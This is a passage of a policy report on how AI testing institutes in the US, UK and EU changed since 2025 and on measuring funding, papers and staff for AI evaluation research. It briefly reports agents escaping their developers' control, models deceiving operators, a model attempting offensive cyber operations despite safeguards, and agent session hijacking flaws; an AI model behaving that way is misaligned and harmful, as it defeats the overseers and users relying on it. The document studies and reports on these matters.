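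The same article describes an early draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. By the time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June, the planned name no longer included "Safety", and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that it also gained the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Lutnick said that companies would want somewhere to have their models checked, but added, "we're not going to regulate it."

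Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. He wrote for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, but the centre's work over the next year supports his claim. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the session about half the time. Later that month the centre published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Its testers used much the same skills as before, on subjects the new administration cared about.

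### Testing without published results

The centre's leadership was much less stable in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head.

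In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, a section on CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. At the end of the month NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and researchers that had advised the institute since 2024. The National (2026) reported that NIST linked the change to Trump's AI action plan. The group's new aims included promoting American AI technology and helping scientists use AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). It still had task groups on testing and measurement and was inviting new members.

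Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, presents AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. These bodies would also set the threshold at which a model needed this attention. The NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the assessments.

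Companies could volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft reportedly said 90 days. Gizmodo, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

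Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that CAISI's research be public wherever possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help later researchers and the organisations that build benchmarks. He also thought CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Budd makes a good case. A university team can try a published test on another model or study why the flaw appeared, but it can do neither with a classified result. Secrecy also limits who can do the work, since the US government rarely grants security clearances to foreign citizens, and American AI laboratories employ many of them. The government has reason to hide a working method of attacking a power grid, but it could still publish the model's overall score.

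Publication didn't stop completely. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship had disappeared from CAISI's reports. The administration's own action plan had asked CAISI to study this subject and, where appropriate, publish its evaluations.

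The centre also continued to write about methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to uplift studies, and has issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Other evaluators can use these documents, but they don't include results for particular American models.

### A framework nobody outside could read

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished it by their deadline of 1 August but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

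The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later the government released 132 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed very little. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy that month.

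When a framework is secret, outside researchers don't know what work the government wants. The EU's Code of Practice specifies which risks matter, how hard to push a model and roughly how long to spend on it, so a graduate student in Toronto can read it and design a better test. The American framework may contain excellent requirements, but only people inside the programme can work towards them. Even an outside company with a team of testers would have to guess what officials might buy next.

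### The September accord and a third name

By September, agents that escaped their developers' control had made the news, and Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September, two years after Newsom's veto, six of them signed the voluntary accord that later led to their promise to hire auditors. Stan reports that they agreed the deadlines with the administration's new Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group, and in October Trump made him responsible for coordinating AI policy.

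By 12 October the testing centre had become CAISSI, a name that includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the same mission as in 2025, in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The article relies on another outlet's account of a White House official, who attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

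In November two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money.

Both sides could be right. CAISI's scientists had spent the spring and summer producing evidence that senior officials could ignore, so more direct access to those officials was worth having. But the office that provides this access also negotiates with AI companies, praises them in public and wants American products to win abroad. A tester who reports to it has reason to word a bad result carefully, and if nobody publishes the result, no outsider can tell whether she did. The story contrasts this with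 car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the data.

The centre was renamed, but its budget changed little. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026, the same ceiling as in 2024. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. *Transformer* puts the centre's funds at about $15 million a year because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

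### Britain changes a word and Brussels changes a date

Britain also renamed its institute in February 2025, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The government announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's subject, since its early work had looked at biased output from language and image models.

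The UK's AI Safety Institute kept working on more than cyber defence after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Five months later it launched the Alignment Project, which pays for some of the most theoretical safety research any government has supported. It also kept studying how people rely on AI and whether chatbots disclose that they are machines. The "security" label seems to have protected this work by giving ministers a reason to fund it that sounded neither anxious nor hostile to business. The institute's leaders were also well connected. *Transformer* notes that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

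The security label puts some researchers at a disadvantage. An economist who studies how AI changes pay in call centres will find it hard to describe her project as security, but an interpretability researcher can truthfully say that a model with hidden goals is a security problem, and he may not need to change his experiments.

In the EU, political pressure delayed some rules. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which gave them part of what they wanted. The main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028. These delays were partly due to late technical standards. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place,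 so the AI Office still needed tests for weapons risks and loss of control.

The delay still affected some research. The Act requires a company that sells high-risk software to examine its training data for bias. A recruitment firm that would have needed this work in summer 2026 can now wait another 16 months, and a small company that hired specialists to provide it may have to survive that long without the customers it expected. But the specialists at least have a date to plan for. To remove the duty, the Commission would need the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting duty by signing an order.

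### What stopped and what survived

Renaming an institute gets more attention than ending a reporting duty, although the second can matter more. The table follows the work itself.

| Work | What happened | Where the demand is now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal reports on large training runs | Cancelled in January 2025 | The EU, California and, from 2027, New York require other disclosures |
| Compulsory audits in California | Vetoed before they began | Six developers have promised to hire auditors |
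| Tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks | Continued, increasingly as national security work | CAISSI, the NSA, the UK institute and the AI Office |
| US government reports on individual models | Mostly stopped in June 2026 | The UK institute, developers and outside evaluators still publish |
| Federal work on fairness and misinformation | Largely dropped or redirected in 2025 | The AI Office, some local laws and a few donors |

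The subjects in the last row lost the most. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members of the consortium a new research agreement that omitted earlier references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". It asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The agreement also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. The action plan, published that July, called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

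Federal agencies had also been customers for this research, because they use AI themselves. In March 2024, the White House budget office issued rules requiring them to check for discrimination in systems that affect people's rights. The rules that replaced these in April 2025 kept testing and impact assessments for important uses but dropped the separate steps on equity. An agency can still hire someone to find out whether its benefits software treats two groups differently, but it has less reason to do so.

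Political demand for one branch of bias research rose in July 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of political neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic both published methods for measuring political bias within the next four months. They may have planned the work already, since users of all parties complain about slanted answers, but a federal sales requirement would have made it more urgent. Researchers who had studied whether a model recommends different jobs to men and women could use many of the same techniques to test whether it argues equally well for both sides of a tax debate. But measuring political bias does not show whether a model steers women away from engineering.

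Some governments still create demand for research on discrimination by AI systems. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU AI Office's contract for sociotechnical risks covers discrimination. But that contract is small and also has to cover several other risks, so it doesn't replace the attention the American federal government used to give the subject.

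Examples of philanthropy rescuing a cancelled official programme are harder to find. No donor seems to have announced that it was taking over a discontinued American project. Donors helped less directly, by funding METR, Apollo Research and other organisations throughout the period when no American law required outside testing. Developers also kept testing their own models and sharing them with the British and American institutes. This kept researchers working and their methods in use, but also let the companies choose which outside findings to publish in their system cards.

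### Whether the capacity was still there

In June 2026 the administration suddenly needed to know whether particular models were dangerous. It told Anthropic to shut off new models because users might get round their safeguards. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter told PBS News that this was the first publicly known intervention of its kind. CAISI's staff seem to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, according to *Transformer*, so the government did not have to start from nothing. Christiano was still at the centre, and many people in Washington considered its technical staff some of the best in government.

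A project that began before the institute was renamed also survived. Scale AI released its chemistry benchmark 20 months after announcing its partnership with the institute, and FedScoop traces the idea for that partnership to conversations in the institute's earliest days. It may have helped that the government owed Scale no money, so there was no funding to cut, and that politicians of every party worry about chemical weapons.

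The testers had lost their connection to anyone with power. The officials who argued over Anthropic's models were mostly from the White House, the Treasury and other parts of the Commerce Department, and CAISI played only a minor part in the discussion. When the administration designed a testing programme, it gave the central job to security agencies. This was a sensible way to get cyber tests quickly, since the NSA has far more money and many expert hackers, but it made poor use of CAISI's team, which had spent two years learning how to test language models.

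British testers filled some of the gap. According to *Transformer*, the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit several vulnerabilities to the UK institute and none to CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws and reported them privately. *Transformer* also depends mainly on funding from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that generally wants such institutes to grow. Still, the difference is what one would expect when the UK institute has had steady support and CAISI has lost two heads in four months.

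Outside auditors missed a chance to gain experience when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If he had signed it and it had survived any lawsuits, they would have been finishing a first year of compulsory audits in December 2026, when the six companies promised to hire them. They would know which records a developer keeps, how long an audit takes and which excuses to expect. Donors paid people to study these problems in the meantime, but auditors can't learn how a company behaves under a legal duty before that duty exists.

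The returning demand is also narrower than before. The June order concerns hacking, and the public knows little about what else the framework covers. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a broader plan in which NIST would set standards on risks including loss of control, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide suggested that security agencies should test whether AI systems help with biological and nuclear weapons, while third parties might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators.

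That division of labour makes sense given who has the expertise today. But it would leave research on deception dependent on organisations with no guaranteed income, unless the law that called for their tests included funding for those tests.

Congress has shown interest in the centre but has been slower to fund it. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. The bill would allow it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed two amendments, one to provide $100 million and one to remove the limit on how many top technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew how much money or how many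 experts it needed.

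## Measuring the shift in money, jobs and papers since 2023

Nobody regularly tracks how much money and labour go into AI safety research, or how much of either goes to evaluation. Two datasets released in 2026 come closest, one covering grants and the other covering papers at the three main machine-learning conferences. They seem to contradict each other. Evaluation received more than 90 times as much identifiable grant money as interpretability, but the conferences accepted 12 times as many papers on interpretability as on dangerous-capability evaluations.

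### Itemised grants

The figures on grants come from a public dataset released in July 2026. Its compiler collected 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation or the publication of an influential paper, and gave each one a date, a source and a research direction. The dataset includes 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million, of which the compiler assigned $680.0 million to specific directions. Most of the other $83.6 million is in donors' broad totals for technical safety, which don't show what the money paid for.

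The dataset has no itemised grants for evaluation before 2024. From 2024 on, it has about $96.7 million in such grants, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Interpretability received about $1 million over the whole period.

Governments supplied 79 per cent of the evaluation money. Canada provided $36.5 million, Australia $19.7 million and the US $10 million for their AI safety institutes, and the EU's tender accounts for $9.8 million. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million for research on evaluation methods, and the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to an industry group of frontier developers, gave $9.2 million. Governments supplied only 44 per cent of all the itemised grants, so evaluation depends on public money much more than the rest of the field does.

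Evaluation received 14 per cent of the classified money. This understates the recent change, because the total includes a decade in which evaluation received nothing. Evaluation received up to 29 per cent of the roughly $335 million in itemised grants from 2024 onwards.

But many of these sums are budgets that governments have announced, not money they have spent. Canada's figure covers five years and Australia's four, while the American figure covers one. The Canadian and Australian money totals $56 million, which would come to about $12 million a year if it were spread evenly.

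The dataset also lists no evaluation grants before 2024, although donors were already funding such work. METR, for example, began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a donor-funded project of the Alignment Research Center. The dataset probably counts some of that support under another heading or in a donor's general total. Its list of funders also leaves out the Audacious Project, a group of donors that committed about $17 million to METR in 2024.

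### What counts as an evaluation grant

The 14 per cent depends on how the compiler classified a few very large grants. The compiler put the Canadian and Australian institutes under evaluation, which is reasonable because testing models is a central part of such institutes' work. But Canada also pays for alignment research, including four projects in the Alignment Project. Someone else might have put both institutes under a general heading, as the compiler did with the taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute.

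| What counts as evaluation | Amount | Share of the $680.0m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The compiler's category, without the Canadian and Australian institutes | $40.5m | 6% |
| The compiler's category | $96.7m | 14% |
| The compiler's category, plus the UK taskforce's first budget | $221.7m | 33% |
| The compiler's category, plus all the UK institute's money | $255.7m | 38% |

The last row is too high because the UK institute's $159 million includes about $34 million for the Alignment Project, which is the opposite of what the row is meant to measure. The rest is the taskforce's £100 million, or about $125 million. The third row leaves out the Alignment Project but still counts all of the taskforce's work as evaluation. The true share is probably between 6 and 33 per cent, a range too wide to be very useful.

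Moving the taskforce would also date the shift a year earlier than the compiler's version does, because evaluation funding would then start with the £100 million Britain announced in 2023.

The most important category, "field-building", covers the funds, fellowships and institutions that support other people's research. It received $326.1 million, almost half of the classified money. A fellowship might train one person to write tests for bioweapons risks and another to study learning theory, but its grant gets a single label. Donations to FAR.AI raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because they support both its technical safety research and its government-facing work. Classifying all of that money as either evaluation or alignment would be wrong.

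### Funders' grants in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, doesn't publish the figures needed to extend the series. The organisation, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 but gave no total for AI. It did announce a $40 million call for technical safety proposals. For 2024, its grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety, but the organisation has said the figure was about $50 million.

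The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, gave $34.9 million in 2025 and planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in autumn 2026. These totals don't separate evaluation from other work.

Smaller programmes are easier to classify. In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced more than $5.2 million for evaluations of biological, cyber and agent-related risks. Founders Pledge's grants for manipulation tests also count as evaluation. The Alignment Project, which funds alignment research instead, gained £12 million in February 2026. That is about $15 million at the dataset's exchange rate, nearly three times the AI Safety Fund's December round.

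The known grants therefore don't show money moving only towards evaluation. They can't show the balance between evaluation and other work in 2026, because the dataset has no distributed grants for that year and several of the main funders had not reported theirs.

### Papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted by the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, up to but not including NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. The compilers published the model's instructions and its reasoning for each paper, so readers can check the decisions.

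The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. There were 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, though the 2026 count comes from only two of the conferences. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
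| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people can't easily judge) | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| The other nine subjects together | 159 | 7% |

These totals cover all eight years, but they still limit how large the shift could have been. Only 215 of the conference safety papers appeared before 2024. Dangerous-capability evaluation has grown from almost nothing, but even if all 55 papers on it came out in 2024 or later, they would make up less than 3 per cent of the 2,113 safety papers from those years. At least 442 interpretability papers appeared in those same years, because no more than 215 could have come earlier.

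Evaluation's share also depends on how papers are classified. The compilers counted red-teaming separately, although testing a model's safeguards is a form of evaluation. Adding the 286 red-teaming papers raises evaluation's share from 2 to 15 per cent. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists the detection of dangerous capabilities as an example of red-teaming, so a different compiler might not have had a separate category for red-teaming. Tests for discrimination, which the EU buys under its contract for sociotechnical risks, would mostly fall into the ethics class and be left out of the safety count.

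There is no official list of what counts as AI safety research. ETO, a project at Georgetown University's CSET that tracks AI research, had to write its own definition of the field. Its *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the main research repositories have no single category for AI safety and that no standard for inclusion is widely accepted.

Other databases therefore differ even in how many safety papers they count. The compiler of the grants dataset also searched a large preprint server for safety-specific phrases and found 3,813 papers from 2025 alone, up from 890 in 2023. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of almost 4,000 papers from several years. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of those, and used an AI model to pick out the ones on safety. This method could easily miss a paper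 on a new subject that cites few of the original 350.

Search terms can change a result even more than citation rules can. When the compiler of the grants dataset stopped counting every preprint that contained the word "interpretability", the total for that subject fell severalfold, because the word is common throughout machine learning. Interpretability still grew quickly under the narrower search, but its size relative to evaluation was very different.

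### Why money and papers disagree

Evaluators publish much of their work outside conferences. A developer needs results before it releases a model, while a conference may take many months to review a paper. Some results can't appear at conferences, such as answers to the private tests that contractors write for the European Commission. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 system cards containing 519 evaluations, more than nine times the number of dangerous-capability papers in the conference data. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since a paper may describe a new test while an evaluation may only rerun an old one.

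*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey with broader inclusion rules, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. The total of 53 is almost as many as the conference data have for eight years. The survey includes blog posts as well as formal papers, but its stated scope excludes misuse and general capability tests.

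Conferences also miss new subjects other than evaluation. They accepted only 9 papers on control, which is one of the Alignment Project's two priorities, and 5 on model organisms, which the EU's Code of Practice names as an evaluation method. In a discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader called counting papers "crude" because it ignores quality and can miss useful work that isn't a paper.

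The grant data, by contrast, understate spending on interpretability, because companies do much of this research with their own money. The field growth analysis discussed below lists about 40 full-time interpretability researchers at Anthropic. If each were paid $300,000 a year, which is probably low for a frontier developer, their pay alone would be $12 million a year, or about 12 times all the itemised interpretability grants since 2005. The grant total also excludes Goodfire's $50 million from investors. The compiler rightly kept investments separate, since investors expect a return.

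Leaving out company money also hides evaluation work. Every frontier developer pays staff to test its models, but none publishes the cost. The dataset separately lists $268.5 million of investment in five companies, most of which sell security products to ordinary businesses. That total doesn't include the $80 million that investors put into Irregular.

Most authors of safety papers also have no visible connection to the donors and organisations in the grant data. The compilers of the conference dataset searched the text of about 2,300 safety papers for affiliations and acknowledgments, and confirmed a link to a known safety organisation or funder in about 600. Among the 954 papers from 2026, they found a link in 150. These counts are minimums, because the compilers estimate that their search missed about 10 per cent of affiliations. Still, most of the growth seems to come from researchers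 at universities and companies who are paid from other sources.

The cost of a paper also varies by type of research. A doctoral student can write a good interpretability paper by studying the internals of a small public model with modest computing power. A trial of whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work needs volunteers, supervisors, a laboratory and safety checks, and it may produce only one report. A million dollars spent on each type would produce very different numbers of papers, even if the results were equally valuable.

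The two datasets are compatible. Governments have put a lot of identifiable money into evaluation since 2023, while academic safety research has grown mainly in other subjects. Neither finding shows how the field's total effort has changed, because company spending could outweigh both.

### Staff at safety organisations

There is no reliable yearly count of people who work on evaluation. The best available estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the number of people in technical AI safety at about 600 in 2025, compared with about 300 in a similar estimate for 2022. The 2025 figure comes from finding organisations with an AI search tool, visiting their websites and estimating how many full-time staff worked on safety.

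The author categorised the UK's AI Security Institute (50 technical staff), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19) as evaluation organisations. Together they had 100 of the 620 technical staff in one version of the data, or 16 per cent.

This share also depends on how staff are categorised. The author counted the European AI Office's 50 staff and the US testing centre's 10 as non-technical, although both bodies assess models and most of the AI Office's safety unit has a technical background. Moving all 60 into technical evaluation would raise the share to 24 per cent. The author put all of Anthropic's estimated 40 safety researchers under interpretability, so anyone there who tests models for sabotage is in the wrong group. Transluce and Goodfire are also listed under interpretability, but OpenAI has since named both as independent assessors.

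The graphs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* go back to 2010, but they don't show how staffing changed. In the comments, the author explains that the model uses each organisation's current number of staff for every year since its founding. All three evaluation organisations have 2023 as their founding year, so the graph's evaluation staff would jump from zero to 100 that year and stay there, even though the UK institute certainly did not start with 50 researchers.

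Commenters gave good reasons to think the total is too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. An academic objected that many researchers work on safety full-time without belonging to an organisation that uses the word "safety". The estimate is better understood as a count of people at recognised safety organisations. It probably overstates the share working on evaluation, because the main evaluators are well known and easy to find.

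### Job advertisements

Job advertisements are dated, so they could show a trend. The largest collection belongs to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers it considers socially valuable. According to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), its job board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, with a new record in January 2025. Some of this growth occurred because the organisation got better at finding jobs.

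*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses the board's safety and security roles from March 2023 to March 2026. If both analyses counted the same kinds of job, the total implies about 125 roles a month after the end of 2024. That would mean hiring was still growing, but more slowly than between 2023 and 2024.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, posted 215 of the roles, which is more than half of the 386 from public institutions and not far below Anthropic's 253. Of the institute's roles, 117 were tagged as research, 84 as policy and 71 as software engineering, and some had more than one tag.

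But the tags describe skills, not subjects. An institute job tagged "research" and "software engineering" could involve building cyber tests or training models to debate each other. The published analysis also combines all three years. It is good evidence that a government institute became a major employer of safety researchers, but it doesn't show how many researchers the institute hired to do evaluations.

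### Fellowships by topic

Fellowships give an earlier view of what new researchers want to study and what their mentors want to teach. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for several months. Its records come closest to showing placements by topic, but the programme has changed what it counts.

| Cohort | What the figures count | Evaluation | Interpretability |
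| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | One third, including demonstrations | One fifth |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations | Not given | 52% |
| Summer 2026 | Mentors' research groups in the empirical track | 11 of 34 | 8 of 34 |

The first row comes from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* and the second from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, in which the organisers said they planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The third comes from *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions that also counts 13 groups on control and oversight.

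Evaluation makes up about a third of the total in both 2023 and 2026, but this is weak evidence that there was no shift. A presentation could feature interpretability and still be about evaluation, and the 2026 figures leave out Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher who selects his fellows separately. The unsigned analysis also classes three of its 11 evaluation groups as borderline, and without them the share falls to 24 per cent.

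MATS cohorts are small enough for a few mentors to change the result. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, so one popular mentor could add several projects on the same subject. MATS also doesn't represent all safety training. Its recent cohorts have about 120 fellows each, while all safety fellowships together were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

It is even less clear what happens to fellows afterwards. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), from the same unsigned project, uses a voluntary 2025 survey that covered employers but not research topics. It lists 94 per cent of one cohort's respondents under AI safety organisations and 100 per cent under frontier labs, so the categories overlap.

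### A better measure

A useful count would start with categories written down before anyone sees the results. Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations need separate categories, because regulators' demand may increase one without the others. Interpretability, alignment training, control and theory should also be separate. Work on evaluation methods would have its own category, since better statistics can help both regulators and alignment researchers. Anyone who later changes the categories should also reclassify the earlier years.

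Large grants often pay for several kinds of work, so the compilers should divide them by the recipient's budget or staff time. When they can't find either figure, they should put the money in an "unknown" category and publish that category's total, because guessing would make the result look more precise than it is.

Two people should classify each item independently. Suppose they go through 200 grants and each marks 60 as evaluation, but they agree on only 45 of those. They also agree that 125 grants are not evaluation, so they agree on 170 of the 200, or 85 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck. If each marked 30 per cent of grants as evaluation at random, they would agree 58 per cent of the time. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

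κ = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance would produce. For most readers, the more useful result is the range for evaluation's share of the grants, which runs from 22.5 per cent if only the agreed cases count to 37.5 per cent if all the disputed ones count too. The compilers should publish that range even if they settle the disputes by discussion.

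The count needs totals as well as shares. Suppose annual funding for the whole field rises from $100 million to $200 million, and evaluation's part of it rises from $5 million to $60 million. The share for everything else falls from 95 to 70 per cent, even though its funding grows from $95 million to $140 million. The count should record spending in the year when the money pays for work and list announced budgets in a separate column. Otherwise a five-year commitment would look like a sharp rise in funding in the first year and a drop in the next four.

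Public, philanthropic and company money need to be counted separately, according to who originally paid. For example, if someone records the entire Alignment Project fund as government money and then adds OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution from the company's own announcement, they count that £5.6 million twice.

Data on company spending will be the hardest to collect. Developers could report how many person-years their staff spend in each category, without disclosing projects or salaries. A trusted outsider could combine the answers and publish only the total for all developers. Even one figure a year, rounded to the nearest 50 person-years, would be much better than the current lack of data. The main weakness of this method is that a company could call ordinary product testing "safety", so the outsider would need to check a sample of the company's records.

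Hiring would be much easier to measure, because the job advertisements already exist. Two people could read a random sample of 300 from each year and classify them by research topic. If 20 per cent of a year's sample were for evaluation, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Samples of that size are enough to detect a large change since 2023, and the work might take two people a couple of weeks.

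## Do evaluation results change decisions?

Even a perfect count of evaluation work wouldn't show whether anyone acts on the results. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can plan a serious cyberattack, and the developer releases it a week later with the same safeguards. The evaluation would have informed the public without making it safer. The case for moving researchers into evaluation therefore depends heavily on how companies and governments respond to bad results.

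### What evaluators said they needed

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) explains how one of the best-known evaluators expected its work to reduce catastrophic risk. In the most direct case, an auditor would find that a model was deceptive or dangerous, and someone would then keep it away from the public, the internet or anything else it could use to do damage.

Apollo also expected tests to help alignment researchers. If tests reliably catch misaligned models in the laboratory, before release, researchers can try a technique, watch it fail and try another, so their first attempt at alignment doesn't have to succeed. Audits might also delay risky models, which would give researchers more time, and striking results might persuade politicians to regulate.

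Apollo Research's auditing plan rested on several assumptions. The first two were that regulations would require independent outside audits and specific actions after a worrying result. If nobody acts on auditors' advice, Apollo wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits". At the time, developers were free to ignore that advice. Apollo conceded that if its assumptions were wrong, auditing might not be a good use of people's talent and time.

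### The case against evaluations

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, thinks those assumptions were plainly wrong. He argues that donors should stop expanding evaluation work and perhaps end it.

His first complaint was that the regulations Apollo needed did not exist. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. Meanwhile, evaluators had attracted money and people that could have gone to campaigning for binding laws.

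Alfour also argues that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Alfour thinks a company that wants to continue its research under those conditions should have to prove that the research won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead let development go ahead until somebody, usually a charity or a public agency, shows that a particular model is dangerous.

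Finally, Alfour says evaluators are not independent. Developers decide whether and when evaluators get access and what they may disclose. He quotes METR's chief executive, who said METR had done some of its early work under confidentiality agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone to a problem. Unnamed insiders told Alfour that they couldn't criticise developers publicly without losing access. He adds that many senior evaluators used to work for the companies they test.

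Readers who replied to Alfour pointed out that the EU, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators. Several also argued, contrary to Alfour, that voluntary testing makes laws easier to pass, because legislators find it hard to pass a rule when nobody knows how to enforce it. If competent testers already work with developers, a law only has to make the arrangement compulsory. One reader compared AI to medicines. American drug makers have had to prove their products work since 1962, when Congress strengthened the law after a public outcry over a drug disaster, and an existing regulator enforced the new rule.

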